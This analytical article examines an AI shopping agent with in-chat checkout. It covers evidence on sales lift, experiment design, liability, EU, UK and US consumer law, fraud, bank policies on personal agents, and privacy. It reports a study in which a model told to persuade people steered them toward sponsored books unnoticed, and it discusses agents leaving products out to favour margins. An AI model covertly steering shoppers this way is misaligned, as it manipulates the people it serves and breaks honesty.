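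In its August 2025 blog post, Constructor also published more modest figures, crediting the AI Shopping Agent with a 10% lift in website revenue, a 6% lift in search conversions and a 7% increase in click-through rate. "Lift" often means the result of an A/B test, and Constructor runs many such tests, but the post doesn't describe one.

A 10% lift for a whole site is consistent with a threefold difference among agent users. Suppose 1,000 visitors would normally place 30 orders. If 50 of them used an agent that really tripled their purchases, their orders would rise from 1.5 to 4.5, and the shop's total would rise by 10%, from 30 to 33. A 25% increase among 400 users would raise the total by the same amount. The retailer should care most about the lift for the whole site, because that is the extra money it takes in.

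### Randomised tests of AI in online shops

A retailer can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which shoppers are offered the AI. If the groups with and without the offer are both large, they will contain about the same share of keen shoppers, so a clear difference in sales must come from the offer of the AI.

In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) analysed seven such experiments at one of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms. They ran between September 2023 and June 2024, and each included tens of thousands to tens of millions of users or products. A chatbot that answered customers' questions before they bought had the largest effect, raising sales by 16.3% compared with offering no live help.

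The other gains were much smaller. Using AI to interpret search queries or write product descriptions raised sales by about 2–3%, and AI-written advertising had no detectable effect. Fang and colleagues attribute the differences partly to what was in place before the AI, since the chatbot replaced nothing and the search tool was added to a system that already used machine learning.

A retailer with knowledgeable staff on live chat should therefore expect less from a shopping agent than a retailer whose customers have nobody to ask. The platform also sold goods from small manufacturers to buyers in over 100 countries, so language was a bigger obstacle than it would be at a retailer like White Stuff. Newer and less active customers benefited most, which suggests that an agent helps first-time visitors more than regulars who already know the range.

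The gains came mainly from higher conversion rates, which rose by 1–22% depending on the experiment, while cart values hardly changed. This is reason to doubt that Constructor's agents caused the 13% higher order value. It's more likely that people planning bigger purchases used the agents.

Returns didn't rise and ratings didn't fall, so the chatbot apparently didn't push people to buy things they regretted. Two of the researchers consulted for the platform during the project and another worked there, but the random assignment and the unimpressive results for advertising make the findings fairly credible.

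Tannenbaum's *Selling in the Wild* is closer to Constructor's product because it tests a sales agent on retailers' own sites. From May to September 2026, the experiment randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to an agent called Javo, an agent running a general-purpose model, or no agent. Some sites also had a group that could chat with human staff. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent (95% confidence interval: 5.1% to 14.9%).

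The 10% includes visitors who never opened the chat, so it is a fair estimate of what a shop gains by installing the agent. It is far below what a shop might expect from "three times as likely".

The choice of model also affected conversion. Among visitors who used the chat, Javo's conversion rate was 21.6% higher than that of the general-purpose agent, which ran GPT-5.2 with the same interface, tools and instructions. OpenAI has since released better models, so the gap may be smaller now. Even so, a retailer can't assume that Constructor's agent, whose models are unnamed, would match Javo. About the same share of chats led to a purchase or other conversion with Javo (11.26%) as with human staff (11.20%), and Javo cost 1.8% as much per conversation.

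These results need more caution than those of Fang and colleagues because Tannenbaum works for the company that makes Javo. Also, the revenue measure subtracts refunds made up to 30 days after the trial ended on 30 September, but the paper is dated 20 October, ten days before that period ended. Refunds in those ten days could have reduced the gain a little.

Conversation doesn't always increase sales. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose a book, some through a search page and others by chatting with an AI. They could then keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that more people would keep the book after a chat.

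Most people can easily choose a book without help. An agent would probably be more useful to someone buying a tent for camping in the mountains in March. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that chat alone makes people buy.

### What a shorter checkout might add

None of these experiments tested payment in the chat. The platform that Fang and colleagues studied did not change its checkout. Javo could search the catalogue, check availability and add products to the cart, but it had no tool for taking payment. In the trial shops, it therefore did roughly what Constructor's agents did before October. Any gain from Agentic Checkout would come on top of the gain from the agent, and could be much smaller.

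The most relevant research on quicker checkout is older than these agents. In a 2023 paper in Management Science, Murat Unal and Young-Hoon Park studied customers of an online retailer that had introduced one-click buying. Customers who adopted it went on to spend over a quarter more, relative to similar customers who hadn't.

Customers chose to sign up rather than being randomly assigned, so some may have done so because they already planned to buy more. Matching them with similar customers reduces that problem but can't eliminate it. The result still makes it plausible that saved payment details increase spending, especially by a shop's repeat customers.

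Agentic Checkout is close to one-click buying only for shoppers with a Link account, since most others have to type in their details as they would in the ordinary checkout. Many ordinary checkouts already offer Apple Pay or a similar wallet, so paying in the chat should be compared with paying quickly one or two pages later. I expect a much smaller gain from saving those pages than from one-click buying.

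Walmart's experience suggests that a payment form in a chat can lead a smaller share of shoppers to buy than a link to the retailer's site, even though the form takes fewer steps. Walmart's Daniel Danker told Wired that the conversion rate inside ChatGPT was about a third of the rate when shoppers clicked out to Walmart's site.

Like Constructor's threefold difference, this comparison isn't proof. Shoppers who clicked out to Walmart's site may have been keener to buy than those who stayed in the chat, so the gap could have appeared even with identical checkouts. The products on sale inside ChatGPT may also have been different.

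But the checkout may also have put shoppers off, since Instant Checkout lacked Walmart's carts and loyalty accounts. Constructor has an advantage because its agent is on the retailer's own site, where shoppers' carts and loyalty accounts exist. Whether Agentic Checkout uses them will probably affect sales more than whether it saves shoppers a page or two.

### How to test the checkout separately from the agent

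A retailer could measure the effect of Agentic Checkout by randomly dividing the people who open its shopping agent into two groups. Both groups would get the same recommendations and answers from the agent. One group would see the payment form in the chat, while the other would see a button that puts the chosen product in the cart and opens the ordinary checkout.

The button has to work well. If shoppers in the second group had to find the product again themselves, Agentic Checkout would look good by comparison with a bad handover.

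The two versions should also be identical until a shopper is ready to pay. If the agent greeted only one group with "You can pay right here!", more people in that group might start chatting, and the groups would no longer be comparable. The retailer should keep each shopper in the same group on later visits, as Tannenbaum's experiment did. Shoppers who aren't signed in may still switch groups when they move from a phone to a laptop, which would make a real effect look smaller.

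The retailer then has to count every purchase, wherever the shopper pays. Suppose each group has 10,000 people. The group with the payment form places 300 orders in the chat and 540 through the ordinary checkout, 840 in total. The other group places 800, all through the ordinary checkout. A sales report would show 300 orders from Agentic Checkout, but the shop gained only 40, because customers would have placed the other 260 anyway.

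Even the 40 could be due to chance, since a difference between 8% and 8.4% often arises by chance in groups of this size. The retailer would need about 74,000 agent users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true increase of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an increase from 8% to 8.8% would take about 19,000 in each. A shop with 2,000 agent users a month would need 19 months for the smaller test, so Constructor would do better to pool the results of many retailers.

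Tannenbaum's experiment counted every visitor to the site, which is right for measuring the effect of an agent. Counting everyone would be wasteful for measuring the checkout, because a payment form inside the agent can't affect shoppers who never open it. If 5% of visitors opened the agent and the shop counted everyone, it would need about 2.7 million visitors in each group to detect the increase from 8% to 8.8%.

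A retailer could also test whether the agent is worth having by adding a third group with no agent. It would have to assign visitors to the three groups when they arrived at the site, before anyone could open the chat. Comparing the group without an agent to the group with an agent and the ordinary checkout would measure the effect of the agent, and comparing the two groups with agents would measure the effect of the payment form.

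More orders wouldn't be enough to show that the checkout helps, since quick payment might lead to more mistakes. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes a randomised test of different sales agents that would measure revenue per visitor and track returns, complaints and unsupported claims. A test of the checkout could track the same problems, along with duplicate orders. The retailer should calculate revenue only after the return period ends, which for Christmas orders could be the end of January.

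The feature will probably help some shoppers more than others, so it would be worth measuring its effect separately for Link users and everyone else, and for first-time visitors and regular customers. The retailer should choose these comparisons before seeing the results. If it made ten independent comparisons and the checkout had no effect on anybody, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one looked statistically significant.

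The retailer could also use the result to decide how much to pay for the feature. If the 40 additional orders were real and each brought in $20 of profit, the retailer would gain $800. That would have to cover any charge from Constructor and any extra cost of running a second payment processor.

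## What can go wrong and who bears the loss

When a purchase in a retailer's chat goes wrong, the retailer usually bears the loss, because it made the sale through its own agent. The shopper is therefore better protected than someone who buys through a personal AI agent, since several US banks now hold customers responsible for what such agents do. But a refund does not undo the harm if the shopper has already eaten a food that is unsafe for them.

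### A wrong answer about hazelnuts

Suppose a shopper with a hazelnut allergy asks a grocer's agent whether a $5 packet of biscuits contains nuts. The agent relies on an old review, written before the manufacturer added hazelnut paste, and says it doesn't. The shopper pays in the chat a minute later.

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had suggested that passengers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare after booking, but Air Canada's employees later told Moffatt that this wasn't allowed.

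According to the law firm Lerners, the chatbot's message linked to a page with the correct policy, but Moffatt didn't read it. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* recounts that the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal disagreed and found that Air Canada owed chatbot users a duty of care and had committed negligent misrepresentation by not taking reasonable care to make the answers accurate. Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* that Moffatt had claimed $880 (Canadian) and won $650.88 in damages.

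The grocer's first defence would be that the product page had the right ingredients. *Moffatt* weakens that defence because, as Business Law Today points out, the tribunal found that a company can't expect consumers to check one part of its website against another. But the shopper also had the packet, and a court might well find that someone with a serious allergy should have read the label before eating, and reduce the compensation.

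*Moffatt* is also a weak precedent. Other courts and tribunals don't have to follow it, and Air Canada lost its contract argument only because it never produced the relevant part of the contract. In an email discussion among law academics, reproduced in Daly (2024), *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Steve Hedley calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Still, it extended existing law only slightly. Companies were already liable for their pre-programmed automated tools, according to *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024), and it would be odd if they could avoid that liability by using a less predictable tool.

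Ordinary sales law may help shoppers more than *Moffatt* does. In the UK, if a customer tells a shop what they need a product for, the product generally has to be reasonably fit for that purpose. Most US states have a similar rule that applies when the seller has reason to know that the buyer is relying on its judgement, though sellers can often exclude it in their terms. A shopper who asks an agent for a tent for the Blue Ridge Mountains in March, rather than just searching for "tent", has stated the purpose in writing, and the retailer probably has a copy.

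The shopper's claim is against the retailer. Whether the retailer can recover any of the money from Constructor depends on their contract, and software suppliers commonly cap their liability, for example at one year's fees. A cap of that size might cover refunds on many small purchases but be too low to cover compensation for a serious injury.

As a safeguard, the agent could show the current ingredients list directly above the payment form, with the allergens highlighted. EU and UK rules already require sellers of packaged food to make the ingredients available before an online purchase. Showing the list doesn't help if the grocer's catalogue is out of date, and the list may omit traces of nuts from a shared production line. A general notice that AI can make mistakes is a much weaker safeguard, because it appears beside every answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

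### The shoes the shop would rather sell

An agent can also steer the shopper while giving accurate answers. Suppose two pairs of $60 running shoes suit a runner equally well. The shop makes $20 on the first pair and $28 on the second, and the second pair's brand also pays for promotion. The agent could decide the sale by leaving the first pair out of its reply.

Constructor sells tools for paid promotion in ordinary search results. In an August 2025 blog post, it advertises Sponsored Listings, which it says "complement" a shop's unpaid results, and recommends guardrails that keep agents "aligned with business goals". The post doesn't connect Sponsored Listings to the agents or explain how an agent would label a paid recommendation. Retailers would need to ask Constructor whether sponsored products can appear in the agents' replies, and shoppers can't assume that an unlabeled reply is free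 of advertising.

The strongest evidence on steering comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, where people chose a book through a search page or a chat. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored. When the search page gave those books better positions, 22.4% of people chose one, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. When an AI model was instructed to persuade people to choose a sponsored book, 61.2% did. Most people didn't notice the steering, and adding a "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce it.

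A label may do so little because it shows only that somebody paid, not that the model chose its arguments to suit the advertiser. If the agent writes that the second pair has better cushioning, the runner may find that convincing with or without a label, and the claim may even be true.

Shops have always steered customers towards particular products. Shop assistants work on commission, brands pay supermarkets for shelves at eye level, and search pages carry advertisements. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a retailer's agent should be neutral. Tannenbaum's trial gives the comparison some support, because a sales agent did about as well as human staff, but it didn't test whether either could push people towards a particular product. In the book experiment, which did test this, persuasive chat was far more effective than placement on a search page.

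The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to shoes. People had little reason to care which book they got, while a runner with sore feet cares a lot about cushioning. The researchers also told the model to persuade, so the result is better evidence of what an agent could do than of what Constructor's agents are doing. Nothing public shows that Constructor or its customers give their agents that instruction.

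EU law requires clear disclosure when someone has paid for a product's position in search results. A court might have to decide whether a chat reply counts as a search result, but a retailer would be unwise to assume that it doesn't. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against advertising that misleads people by looking like independent advice.

Keeping sponsored products out of the agent's own recommendations would work better than labelling them. The shop could show them in a separate row and not tell the language model which products were sponsored, so the model couldn't describe those products more flatteringly because of the sponsorship. But the ranking software could still favour products with high margins, and these would carry no label because no advertiser had paid. A retailer could check for this by running the same few hundred requests with the commercial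 goals switched on and off, then comparing how well the recommended products met the requests.

### What a shopper must see before paying

The rules on online orders still apply when the checkout moves into a chat. Suppose a shopper in Germany buys €60 shoes with €6 delivery. EU rules require the shop to show the main characteristics of the shoes and the total price of €66, clearly and prominently, directly before the shopper places the order. A product card from ten messages earlier probably isn't enough, so the payment form should repeat the model, colour, size and total.

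Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, the button must also make clear that pressing it commits the shopper to pay. The directive's standard wording is "order with obligation to pay", but it accepts equally unambiguous alternatives, such as "Buy now". "Confirm" or "Continue" would be risky, because the contract doesn't bind the shopper if the wording is wrong.

In a 2022 case about a German hotel booking, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that only the words on the button count, not the rest of the booking process. A retailer therefore can't rely on the chat messages above the form to make up for a vague button, even if they make it obvious that the shopper is about to spend money.

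Letting shoppers order by typing "yes" would be riskier still. The rule applies to a button "or a similar function", and a message box has no label about payment. A shopper might also type "yes" to answer a question about size and buy the shoes by mistake. Agentic Checkout seems to avoid this problem by using a payment form, although the launch coverage doesn't include the button's wording. With Stripe's embedded card fields, the developer normally supplies the final button, so the wording probably comes from Constructor's interface library or the retailer.

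EU shoppers generally have 14 days from delivery to withdraw from an online purchase without giving a reason. The shop then refunds the price and the standard delivery charge, though the shopper may have to pay for the return. If the shop didn't tell the shopper about this right, the period can last up to a year longer. Some goods are excluded, including food that spoils quickly.

Since 19 June 2026, shops selling online in the EU have also had to provide a clearly labelled function for withdrawing from a purchase. A shop could put it in the customer's account and link to it from the confirmation email. The shop has to send that email anyway, because it must confirm the contract in a form the customer can keep, and a chat window that the shop can clear doesn't qualify.

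EU shoppers can also withdraw by making any clear statement, so someone might type "I don't want these shoes any more, please cancel" into the chat where they bought them. If the agent replies with a summary of the returns policy and nobody records the request, the shopper may reasonably believe they have withdrawn. It would be safer to pass such messages to the returns system or to a person. A wrong answer about refunds would also closely resemble the facts of *Moffatt*.

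The UK kept the EU's button rule and 14-day period after Brexit, but the new withdrawal function isn't part of UK law. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaches of consumer law without first going to court. That gives a large retailer a good reason to check the form before switching it on.

US law is looser. No federal rule dictates the wording of the order button. The three-day federal "cooling-off" rule covers sales at places such as the buyer's home, not ordinary online shopping, so whether an American can return shoes that fit badly depends mainly on the shop's policy and state law. Sellers must have a reasonable basis for expecting to ship within the time they promise, or within 30 days if they don't promise a time, and must offer a refund if they can't. They also have to present their terms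 clearly enough for a court to find that the buyer agreed to them, which is harder when the terms are behind a small grey link in a narrow chat window.

Constructor offers the feature worldwide, but the same checkout form won't meet every country's rules. An American retailer that ships to Germany needs to change the checkout button and the information around it based on where the shopper lives.

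### Stolen cards and disputed orders

A thief with a stolen card number can use it in a chat checkout much as in any other. Suppose the thief orders the $70.80 running shoes and the real cardholder reports the payment. The bank refunds the cardholder and takes the money back from the retailer, which has already shipped the shoes. This reversal is called a chargeback.

If the shoes and delivery cost the shop $46 and the payment processor charges $15 for handling the dispute, the shop loses $61, or the profit on about three ordinary pairs. When the cardholder's bank has confirmed the buyer's identity through 3-D Secure, the bank generally bears the loss from a stolen card, which gives retailers a financial reason to accept the interruption the check causes.

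Fraudsters also make many small purchases from shops to find out which stolen cards still work. Stripe's *AI shopping assistants* warns that they can use AI agents to do this at scale. A new payment form in the chat gives them another place to try. The retailer can limit the number of attempts and block suspicious patterns, but strict limits will turn away some genuine customers, such as a shopper who mistypes a card number three times.

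A shopper who pressed the button to pay may later dispute the charge by saying that "the bot bought it", but has little chance of winning a claim that the payment was unauthorised. The retailer can answer with the record of the payment session, the delivery address and any confirmation code that Link sent to the shopper's phone. It should also keep a copy of what the payment form displayed, since a chat transcript alone might not show that the shopper saw the total.

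The same shopper may have a strong claim that the goods were wrong. If the agent described a coat as waterproof and it isn't, the shopper can still ask the retailer for a refund after approving the payment and, if that fails, dispute the charge with the bank. Proof of the shopper's identity doesn't protect the retailer in this kind of dispute. In the UK, the credit card company shares responsibility for a seller's misrepresentation if the item costs more than £100 and no more than £30,000.

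### When the customer's own agent paid

Who bears the loss is less clear when a customer lets Muse or another personal agent shop for them. Suppose the customer asks for navy shoes and the agent orders royal blue ones. The shop delivered what the agent ordered, so the customer can't easily claim that the shoes weren't as described. The customer's bank can't easily resolve the dispute either, because it may see what the agent spent but not what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026).

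For shoes, the simplest answer is to send them back. A non-refundable flight to the wrong city would be much worse.

A coalition of global banks warned that agents buying on consumers' behalf could expose card details and weaken payment security, as Revell (2026) reported in September in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*. Banks then detected personal agents operating in customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. By mid-October, Citi, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase were restricting agents' access to accounts.

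Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America said it would keep its limits on AI agents until it had worked out who was liable for payments that an AI authorised. The bank also wants a human to approve money leaving an account. The banks have another motive for caution, since they have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest.

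In November, banks put the risk on customers more explicitly. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reported that the three banks had warned customers they could be liable for agents' mistakes. In the online user agreement it updated that month, Citi (2026) cautions customers against using outside AI agents at all. If a customer lets one into an account anyway, Citi will treat everything the agent does as authorised, even if it misunderstands or exceeds its instructions. The same applies if the agent leaks the customer's login details and somebody else uses them.

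Wells Fargo's terms are milder. Since 24 November, the bank may treat requests that arrive through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, according to *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026).

The new section of Citi's terms covers agents that use its website or app, for example to transfer money. An agent that enters a card number at a shoe shop never logs in to Citi, so the section doesn't appear to apply. Older card terms might apply instead. The agreement for the Macy's card from Citi makes cardholders pay for transactions by other people whom they let use the account, even if the cardholders didn't intend to be responsible. The bank wrote that with relatives and friends in mind, and a court would have to decide whether software counts as one of these "other people".

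A bank also can't override consumer law through its terms, and Citi's terms make an exception for applicable law. Backbase's *AI in banking* explains that US rules on electronic transfers limit a customer's loss from an unauthorised payment to $50 if the customer reports it within two days. The limits are higher for later reports. But the rules generally don't treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access. The banks argue that giving an agent a login is much the same.

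That argument is fairly strong when an agent makes a mistake, since the customer chose to use the agent. It is weaker when a thief steals the login from the agent's provider, because the customer never gave the thief access and US law doesn't let customers sign away their protection against unauthorised transfers. Citi's clause on leaked credentials therefore seems the most open to challenge.

Credit and debit cards also give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, according to the PYMNTS account of the panel. US credit card law lets customers dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Debit card law mainly covers unauthorised transfers and processing errors, and the money has already left the account by the time the shopper disputes a purchase. Someone trying out a personal agent would be better off giving it a credit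 card with a low limit than a debit card or a bank login.

A New York enforcement attorney on the panel argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. There is a good case for this, because the provider can fix the software and spread the cost of errors across millions of users, while a customer can do little except stop using it. But it can be hard to prove what the instructions were. "Get me some decent running shoes" could describe many different products, and a customer who regrets a purchase has a reason to remember the request differently. A signed record of what the customer approved, such as the one OpenAI keeps for ChatGPT Wallet, would settle many of these cases, but it won't cover choices that the customer left to the agent.

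The rules may change soon. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies treat customers unfairly.

None of this uncertainty applies to a shopper who pays in Constructor's checkout, who has the same rights as after any other card purchase.

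### Private details in a shopping chat

People tell a shopping agent things they wouldn't type into a search box. A request for gluten-free bread "because my son has coeliac disease" reveals a child's medical condition, and a question about maternity jeans may reveal a pregnancy before the shopper's family knows. If the shopper then pays, the retailer can connect the conversation to a name and address.

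The EU and UK give health information extra legal protection, and a retailer usually needs the shopper's explicit consent to use it. The retailer remains responsible for the data when a supplier such as Constructor processes it on the retailer's behalf. Constructor advises retailers to disclose how they use shoppers' data and to offer consent banners and opt-outs. But a banner shown when the page loads is a poor way to get consent for a medical detail that comes up twenty minutes later.

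American retailers also risk lawsuits under California's wiretapping law. Shoppers there have brought many, arguing that the company supplying a shop's chat software was secretly listening to their conversations. The results have varied. A clear notice before the first message is an easy precaution.

Retailers could avoid much of the problem by keeping less data. The agent needs to remember "gluten-free" until the shopper has finished, but the shop doesn't need the sentence about the son a year later. However, the transcript may be the only evidence of what the agent told a shopper about hazelnuts, and deleting conversations quickly would destroy it. A sensible compromise would be to keep conversations that led to an order until the period for returns and disputes has passed, restrict who can read them, and delete the rest within days.
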